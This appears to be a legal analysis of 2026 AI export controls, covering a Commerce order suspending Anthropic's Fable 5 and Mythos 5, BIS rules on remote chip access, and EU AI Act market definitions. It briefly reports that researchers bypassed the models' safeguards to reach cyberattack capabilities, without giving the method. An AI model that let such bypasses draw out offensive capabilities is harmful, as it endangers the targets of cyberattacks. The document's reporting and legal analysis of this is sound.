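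Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone that night, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply but objected to one narrow bypass being grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

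On 26 June Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic supply the model without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models.

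Some accounts say Fable 5 returned much earlier. Corsummit (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic restored it on 18 June with access restricted by nationality. This contradicts Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the controls had ended and that Fable 5 would return to users globally the next day. Four members of Congress also mentioned the model's "continued unavailability" in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June. The mistake may have come from a change to Anthropic's privacy policy, which, according to HSF Kramer, now allows the company to collect data on citizenship and nationality.

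### Whether a model is an item

Commerce never published a full legal defence of the order, so lawyers have had to reconstruct one from the letter. To cover ordinary users, the department's argument needs three premises:

1. The model is an item under the export rules.
2. A foreign person who uses the model remotely receives an export or release of it.
3. The provisions Lutnick cited allow a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

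Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The closest precedent was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The regulations include "models" in their definition of technology, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and almost certainly does not refer to anything like Fable 5.

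Technology must also be information needed to develop, produce or use another item. In his letter, Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary.

The government has a good case that the export rules cover model weights. The rules apply to almost everything located in the United States, including items on no control list, and BIS can require a licence for any such item if it finds an unacceptable risk of diversion. It therefore did not need the Diffusion Rule to control weights. Weights also fit the ordinary idea of software or technology quite well, since anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. An Anthropic employee who sent the weights to Beijing would plainly have exported something, and one who gave a copy to a foreign colleague in California would probably have made a deemed export.

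Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees who work with the weights, but not ordinary users. In the short term, it might even keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exemption for published software. The exemption does not fit the weights, which Anthropic keeps on its own servers. It is a stronger objection to the government's claim about access, because if using Fable 5 amounts to receiving the model, Anthropic had already given the model to anyone who opened an account, which looks a lot like publication. The government could reply that customers accept terms restricting what they do with the model's answers. Neither argument has much bearing on Mythos 5, which was never open to the public.

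### Whether remote use exports the model

Before 2026, BIS had issued three advisory opinions on remote computing, and the software industry has relied on them ever since. In the first, BIS (2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the regulations because the provider does not ship or transmit any "commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. But if it also sent customers unpublished manuals or technical advice on how to use the system, those would be subject to the regulations.

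According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a second BIS opinion, in 2011, did not require a deemed-export licence for foreign staff who administer a cloud provider's computers. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) explains that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. This opinion helps Anthropic less than the others, because foreign engineers at an AI company work on the company's own technology.

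The third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to model access. A company had asked about online stores in which customers use software on the seller's servers instead of downloading it. BIS replied that the foreign user sends data to an American server, which processes it and sends back the result, and found "no export of software". The question included encryption software that certain foreign governments would have needed a licence to download. BIS decided that those governments could use it on a server in the United States without a licence.

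Someone who types a question into Fable 5 does much the same thing. The question goes to a server, the model processes it there, and the server sends back an answer. If BIS applied its 2014 reasoning, it would treat the user as receiving the answer but not the model.

The opinions do not settle whether giving access to a frontier model is an export. BIS wrote them in reply to particular companies and warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS can also change its interpretation, although courts give more weight to one that an agency has held consistently. More importantly, BIS added in the 2014 opinion that there "may be export of technology" even where there is no export of software. A frontier model can return technical information that the customer never had, whereas an accounting program returns the customer's own figures in a new form.

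Commerce might also argue that giving access to a model is a slow way of exporting its abilities, because foreign laboratories can copy the model by using it. In "distillation", a developer sends a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this.

Harvard Law Review compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to the human-readable source code. Skilled programmers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Sending object code abroad is still an export, though an Anthropic customer does not receive the object code. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it would be a much better reason to restrict bulk use than to bar a Canadian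 programmer from asking for help with a few lines of code.

Experts who spoke to Reuters similarly said that companies generally deploy AI models through remote access, which the export regulations do not control. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover the "mere usage" of models. Under the existing rules, this part of the government's argument is much weaker than the objection to it.

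### The narrower argument about dangerous answers

Commerce has a better case if it controls what the model produces. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have wanted to address the models' offensive output rather than claim power over AI models in general. Rozenshtein explains that an answer may itself be technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use cyberattack equipment or software that the regulations already control. The developer clearly transmits the model's answers to the user, so the government would not have to show that using the model reveals the model itself.

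Under this theory, a foreign customer who obtained working plans for a controlled attack tool from Mythos 5 would have received an export, while a summary of a court judgment would not be controlled. BIS would also have to check each kind of answer against its existing control list, including the entries on intrusion software, and exclude information that is already public.

Lutnick's letter instead restricted the models by name, without identifying a type of answer or a controlled item that the answers related to. Harvard Law Review adds that a ban on access covers answers that do not yet exist, and that potential access is not a release. The government would therefore have to defend the order as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not keep dangerous answers from foreign users.

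The strength of that defence depends on how serious the bypass was. Sacks claimed it gave access to "the operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested the Amazon technique and reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

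If Anthropic is right, a blanket ban did little to keep this information from foreign intelligence services, which could have obtained it from other models. But the comparison with those models covers only what the Amazon researchers found. A government might reasonably fear that a second bypass would expose more dangerous abilities of the underlying model, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such techniques. This is a reason for caution over Fable 5, but it does not explain why the law would treat harmless answers as exports in the meantime.

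### Whether one letter can cover every foreign person

Lutnick cited two provisions, and both apply only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. If using a model remotely is none of these, the provisions do not cover it, however dangerous the model is. Even if Commerce is right that giving access is an export, the provisions raise other problems.

Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for "specific" exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict supply to everyone who is not American. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence services, but call a licence requirement with no limit on country or use unprecedented.

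The government can reply that a Chinese intelligence service would more likely use a front company in a third country than sign up under its own name, so a ban limited to customers in China would be easy to evade. The provision covers diversion as well as direct supply, so it can apply to a sale in a friendly country if there is a real risk that the item will be diverted. But that reasoning is hard to extend to every customer in every country, because the word "specific" would then exclude almost nothing.

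The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, suits a worldwide requirement better because it contains no list of countries. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Act lists telling a company that it needs a licence as one such control. According to an export-control expert cited by Reuters, Commerce had never used this power before.

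But the section applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and, if not, why he thought he could bypass it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard.

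S&P Global (2026) reports that the order had not gone through an interagency review, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that "is informed" letters do not need one. He may well be right about the letters in general, but his answer does not show that the government had first identified the models as an emerging technology, a separate step under section 4817. Section 744.22 does not require that step, but the list of countries limits its reach.

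### Powers that do not require an export

BIS can restrict some services even if they are not exports. In its 2009 opinion, BIS told cloud providers that their service was not subject to the export regulations, but it also warned them about section 744.6. That section requires Americans to get a licence before performing any service they know will directly help someone make or use chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries. Knowing includes being aware of a high probability that the service will help in this way. A provider that knew a customer was using its computers to design a nerve agent would therefore have no defence in the fact that it had shipped nothing.

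Since 2021 the section has also covered support for military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS could therefore have told Anthropic not to serve particular customers it suspected of working for those services, and the three opinions on cloud computing would not have prevented this. Such an order would have matched the risk Lutnick described without cutting off Canadian programmers, and Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for nearly everyone.

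Another possibility is the Treasury Department's sanctions programme, which rests on IEEPA and already restricts some cloud services to Russia. According to Harvard Law Review, this is an even weaker basis for an order like the one against Anthropic. IEEPA does not let the President restrict "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

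BIS could also write a public rule. Mayer Brown mentions a temporary control-list category, 0Y521, where BIS can place a newly identified technology while it works out permanent controls. If BIS published technical thresholds there, every developer would know which models concerned the government. This would address the complaint that Commerce singled out one company, but BIS would still need to show that remote use is an export before it could restrict ordinary access.

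### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to items covered by the export rules. The bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown treats it as evidence that BIS did not already have this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it. Rozenshtein likewise writes that the House felt it needed to act because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online.

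The inference is reasonable but not very strong. Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Supreme Court has repeatedly warned against reading old statutes in light of later bills that did not pass. The Court does sometimes count Congress's refusal to grant a power against an agency that claims it, as in *West Virginia v. EPA*, but Congress has not refused the power here because the bill is still pending.

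The bill shows that in 2026 many legislators and companies thought the existing rules did not cover remote access. BIS's own opinions are better evidence that the rules don't cover it, because they come from the agency that wrote the rules and apply them to specific facts. If the bill became law, BIS would no longer have to argue that using a model releases it. But the model would still have to count as an item, and BIS would still need a basis for requiring a licence.

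### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. NDTV reports that the order had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime.

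According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that the models and their answers were informational materials. The case could have produced the first ruling on whether access to a model is an export. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

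No judge had ruled on any of them, so the outcome doesn't show whether the order was lawful. A company drops a case like this because it has its product back. If Legion had continued the case, the government would have argued that there was nothing left to decide, and Legion would have had to persuade the court that Commerce was likely to impose a similar order again.

The court might also have ruled against Legion without approving the government's reading of "export". The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of what BIS does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging federal agencies. *Loper Bright*, which told judges to interpret statutes for themselves, was a decision about the Administrative Procedure Act. A challenger can still claim that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, but the Supreme Court stressed in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission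 v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) says that courts tend to give the government leeway on national security, and advises against assuming that they would reject the government's defence.

A developer could get a fuller hearing by ignoring a letter and defending itself when the government prosecuted. The court would then have to decide what "export" means before convicting anyone. Few companies would take that risk, since the maximum penalties under the Act include a $1 million fine for each violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. BIS can therefore use a doubtful reading of its powers for a long time before any court examines it.

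### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

Several critics argue that the government now has, in effect, a licensing system for frontier models. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed mandatory preclearance, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order against Anthropic as just that, "applied with even less process". HSF Kramer ask how voluntary the review can be when a developer that skips it may face sudden export controls.

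Kessler's testimony supports them. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer stays outside the executive order's process, and that the industry now knows this. In effect, he was telling developers that a company that declined a voluntary review might receive a letter like Anthropic's.

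Developers have also behaved as if they needed permission. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no public export order. It called the arrangement a short-term step and said such reviews were not sustainable. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* quotes Lutnick's statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them and significant computing power.

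Legally, a licensing system makes it unlawful to act without permission. Anthropic needed permission of that kind from 12 to 30 June, and only for supply to foreign persons. The executive order did not impose a similar requirement on developers generally, and nothing else did, so a developer that released a model without offering it for review would not have broken the law. To impose one, BIS would first have to send the developer a letter, which would be open to all the objections that Anthropic's was.

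The voluntary review also lacks the main benefit of a licence, which is that the holder can rely on it. If Reuters' source is right, the government tested Fable 5 and approved its release, then restricted the model three days after launch. The executive order left the criteria for covered models to be set later, and HSF Kramer found in late June that the government had not published them. A developer could therefore cooperate fully and still not know whether it could safely sell its model.

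The critics are right about the pressure, but the law does not already require approval, if that is what they mean. The distinction matters less to a company that is losing sales. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public and could not easily wait months for a court to decide whether BIS had exceeded its powers. Such a threat can work even if its legal theory is weak, as long as obeying costs the company less than fighting.

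Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statute with a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should create a proper framework if the government intends to switch frontier models on and off. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on releases, although he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

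A later order might be less disruptive even without new legislation. The letter of 12 June restricted only foreign persons, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. If Anthropic uses its new privacy policy to collect nationality data, it could obey a similar letter and keep serving customers in the United States. The government might then find it easier to send such a letter.

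## Renting out computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a firmer basis for regulating the rental of computing power than for regulating model access, because the chips in a data centre are physical goods that someone had to ship there. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes some of those shipments depend on who will use the chips over the internet. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until January.

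Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, but most of the industry thought that the company could still rent those chips in someone else's data centre outside China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand then fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries such as Malaysia, where new data centres served Chinese customers remotely. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that its rule on remote access was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls in this way, and that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this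 unusual remark as a sign that the government was divided.

The rule affects a developer such as Google when it rents out chips abroad. It also affects developers that rent chips there for their own use, because the data centre's operator must ask whom they work for.

### What triggers the licence requirement

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a company needs a licence if

1. it exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country certain advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software and technology,
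2. knowing that they are destined for a data centre
3. that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance"
4. to or for a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

The embargoed countries are China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and about 20 others. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore a covered customer, but a French bank isn't covered just because it employs Chinese engineers. This scope is much narrower than that of the June order against Anthropic, which applied to every foreign person in the world.

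Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability. BIS also expects a chip seller to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS seems to consider who controls a company as well as who owns it, so a spin-off with a new head office may still be covered.

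Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported, and that a "transfer" can only take place within a foreign country. The section therefore doesn't stop a Beijing company from renting 2,000 chips in Virginia from an American provider, though BIS's separate restrictions on helping weapons programmes and military intelligence services still apply. If the provider shipped those chips to Norway for the same customer, it would need a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres that US companies operate.

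### Counting the chips

Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed. It depends on how many multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Because that is two steps, the formula contains a factor of two:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

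Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832, so 758 H100s, enough to fill about 95 standard servers, exceed the threshold of 12,000,000. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be enough.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence. A customer with 758 H100s also has far too few to train a frontier model from scratch. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the size of training run that California's SB 1047 would have covered. The customer could still use them to adapt an existing model or run one for many users, and BIS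 says it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models.

The threshold applies to the computing power that covered companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s stays below it if those companies can use only 700 of them. It is less clear whether BIS adds together the computing power used by different customers. WilmerHale says the count covers the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests that two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed the limit. But BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "an entity", and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to keep a tally for each customer group.

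BIS counts the computing power of "linked data centers" together, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's work between them. Linked data centers share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a unified whole, and a digital link is sufficient. If a provider gives a Shanghai company 400 H100s in Norway and 400 in Japan, and the provider's software runs both sites as one pool, the company has access to 800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power for covered customers separate from everyone else's.

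### Chips already in place

If a Norwegian data centre bought 1,000 H100s in 2025 to serve European hospitals and rented them all to a Shanghai developer in 2027, BIS would treat the switch as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips hadn't moved. The export regulations define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. The operator would need a licence even if another company had imported the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), companies that ship chips without a licence must now warn the recipient about this requirement.

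A data centre that was already providing this much computing power to covered companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. Section 744.24 restricts only exports, reexports and transfers. If the Norwegian centre had been renting the same chips to the same Shanghai developer since 2025, it would do none of these by continuing. BIS could still make it hard for the operator to buy new chips, which is a serious threat in a business that replaces its hardware every few years, but that would not make the existing rental unlawful.

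BIS will consider applications case by case. Katten contrasts this with direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which BIS presumes it will refuse, except for some lower-performance chips. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting a powerful chip in Europe than of buying one.

### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if the covered company uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, as online shops and social media companies do. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The supplier must still report the arrangement, including the customer and the amount of computing power.

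The word "exclusively" narrows the exception considerably. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show each shopper, but not if the same system also wrote descriptions of the shoes. Katten also found a contradiction in BIS's explanation of the rule. One passage says that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, while the rest of the rule exempts such systems with no time limit. The passage may be a drafting mistake, but Katten tells clients to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

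### Training or supplying a model for a covered company

The requirement can apply even when a covered company doesn't rent the chips itself. In a passage that Holland & Knight quotes, BIS extends it to a data centre whose customer comes from elsewhere but is training a model for a covered company, taking part in such training, or "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI, and D:5 is the export regulations' label for the embargoed countries.

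In a hypothetical case, a French company rents 800 H100s in Norway, and the chip supplier or the data centre operator knows how the company plans to use them.

| What the French company does | Whether section 744.24 requires a licence |
|---|---|
| Trains a model under contract for a Shanghai company | Yes |
| Trains or runs a model and gives the Shanghai company a copy | Yes, on BIS's wording |
| Runs a chatbot that the Shanghai company uses among many other customers | Unclear, but probably not |
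| Runs the same chatbot on chips in the United States | No |

The licence in these cases is for the chips, and the French company does not need one for the model. Timing could also matter, because if the company trained the model for its own use, gave up the chips and only later decided to sell a copy in Shanghai, nobody would have known of a prohibited use while it was using the chips.

Ordinary model access is the difficult case. A developer that lets a business use its chatbot is, in everyday language, providing a model to that business, and BIS has not defined "remote access". But the threshold depends on how much computing power goes to covered companies. A Shanghai firm with 50 chatbot accounts uses a few chips for a few seconds at a time, far less than 758 H100s. The rule could cover this access only if BIS counted every chip that runs the chatbot, including those serving other users.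 A single Chinese business customer would then bring a large chatbot service under the rule, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's stated aim of restricting "significant volumes" of computing power. Private users in Shanghai are even further outside the rule because individuals have no headquarters.

A covered company might instead pay a developer to reserve 800 H100s that run the developer's model for it alone. The company would never control the chips directly, but it could use their full capacity. BIS would have a good argument that this is access to computing power, even though the contract describes it as model access.

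### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rescission removes the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for chips, its ranking of countries into tiers and its control-list entry for model weights.

BIS can still require a licence for particular exports of model weights, but no standing rule on weights applies to developers. The companies that supply and run foreign data centres do have a detailed standing rule to follow, which covers chips.

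### Whether BIS is regulating a service

WilmerHale argues that the new rule makes a large exception to BIS's 2009 advice that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, even though the statute has not changed. BIS had called on Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

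BIS describes the rule as "a logical extension of existing controls". This is convincing for new shipments, because the exporter sends a physical chip abroad and BIS has long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with an item, for example whether it will help build missiles. The 2009 advice to companies that rent out computers did not address chip sellers. BIS had also already used licence conditions to deal with remote users. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made some chip sales to China depend on whether the buyer screens its customers.

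BIS's position is weaker when a data centre only changes customers. If, as BIS said in 2009, a remote customer receives no item, the data centre arguably remains the chips' end user whoever rents them. BIS then has to show that the chips' end use has changed. Switching from analysing hospital scans to training a Chinese company's model probably counts as a change, but switching from one company's chatbot to another's is more doubtful because the chips do the same work.

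BIS also claims its rules already covered some rentals. The 2023 control requires a licence for chips sent to most countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another listed place. BIS now says the control has always included chips for a data centre where such a company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. It adds that companies that broke the rule should report themselves.

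The old and new controls cover different rentals. If a Chinese company uses 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre, it is the main user but far below the new threshold, so only the old control applies. If it rents 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre, only the new control applies.

BIS's reading of "for an entity" is possible, but its earlier statements suggest a different one. The example in BIS's regulation is a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider in another country, which would receive the chips itself. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published less than six months before the new rule, BIS described the provision as an "end-user control" on exports "to" such entities. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS treated the training of models for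 Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. If many of those rentals already needed a licence whatever their purpose, that would have been an odd way to describe them.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and they would be hard to enforce. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if it unfairly surprises companies. Even a correct reading may not justify a penalty. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the EPA's interpretation of a rule on toxic waste but cancelled General Electric's fine, because the company could not have known what the rule required. A data centre that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2024 could make the same argument and cite BIS's 2009 advice. This argument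 would be much harder to make for a rental that began after 19 November 2026.

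## Placing a model on the European market

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, avoids most of BIS's difficulty with the word "export" because it covers giving someone access to a model as well as giving them a copy. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any developer that places such a model on the Union market, for example by selling chatbot subscriptions in France. They apply regardless of where the developer trained the model or where the servers are.

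### The market terms

The Act distinguishes models from systems. GPT-6 Astra is a model, while ChatGPT, which joins a model to an interface and other software, is a system. *Article 3* of the Act, which the European Commission publishes online, defines four terms that determine who has duties and when those duties begin.

| Term | Meaning | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Making available on the market | Supplying a model or system for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity | Models and systems |
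| Placing on the market | Making it available there for the first time | Models and systems |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system for first use directly to the organisation that will use it, or for one's own use in the Union | Systems only |
| Provider | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark | Models; a similar definition covers systems |

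If a Californian developer first offers its model to French customers on 1 March, it places the model on the market that day and becomes the model's provider under the EU AI Act. Later sales count only as making the model available. A hospital that builds its own system for sorting patients puts that system into service without selling anything, but the Act has no equivalent term for models.

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The definition leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic)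 and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much computing power its training used.

The guidelines bind neither developers nor courts. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines until the Court disagrees.

The Commission also considers that a model's life begins with the large initial training run, and that whatever the developer later builds from that run is still the same model. On this view, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are probably one model under the Act because they share an underlying model.

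### Models with systemic risk

The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could therefore do damage across the Union, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047.

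The count includes all the computing that improved the model. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it counts the computing used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the computing used for safety tests.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate how much a model will use before the main training run starts, so the notice may come long before any sale. The developer can argue that its model is weaker than the figure suggests, but it carries the burden of proof and must comply in the meantime. It cannot cite its safeguards in this argument, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model still carries the risk even with good filters.

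The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection about small but capable models such as o1-mini, although the Commission would first have to notice how capable the model was.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, all providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Most must also document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

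### Why a free release can be commercial

A developer makes a model available only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity". The definition continues "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a free model can also qualify, depending on the setting in which the developer supplies it.

The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product rules, which describes commercial activity as supply in a business-related context. Whether a supply counts as commercial depends on how regularly the supplier provides the product, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists normally don't count, but supplies by a nonprofit that operates in a business context can.

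A company acts commercially when it offers a free chatbot to attract subscribers, or gives away model weights to sell cloud services or weaken a competitor's product. A student who posts a homemade model once is probably not acting commercially. University laboratories are harder to classify, though there is a hint in how the Commission set the threshold in its guidelines. It raised the draft figure of 10^22 operations to 10^23 after deciding that some of the smaller models it had used as examples, which academic groups and research nonprofits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

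The Act also has an exemption for open-source models, which depends on whether the developer "monetises" the model. This is a separate test from whether the developer acts commercially. Under the guidelines, a company that publishes weights for anyone to use and sells optional technical support does not monetise the model. It may still be acting commercially, in which case it is a provider with fewer duties.

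### General and restricted access

General access is the clearest case of placing a model on the market. Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, includes access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send questions to a model on someone else's servers. The European Commission adds cloud services, website chatbots and mobile apps. These all count even though the customer doesn't receive the weights, so a developer could not use BIS's 2014 opinion on cloud software to argue otherwise to EU regulators.

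Offering restricted access also counts as placing a model on the market, because the definition sets no minimum number of customers. One of the Commission's examples is copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, which may involve a single buyer. A developer that sells a model for finding software flaws to only three banks in Frankfurt has placed it on the market. The number of users matters mainly for designation, where one of the signs the Commission looks for is at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

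The developer might reply that its few customers are only testers, which is sometimes a good argument. RTP's *Comissão Europeia assegura que UE está "na linha da frente"* reports that in September 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra to assess their capabilities. Lending a model to a public agency for that purpose looks more like an inspection than commercial supply. But a bank that uses the model to repair its own systems is a customer, even during an unpaid trial.

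This point may hardly matter for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model, Anthropic became its provider when it first offered either version in the Union. Limiting Mythos 5 to a small group of partners would then not have kept the model outside the Act.

### Open weights

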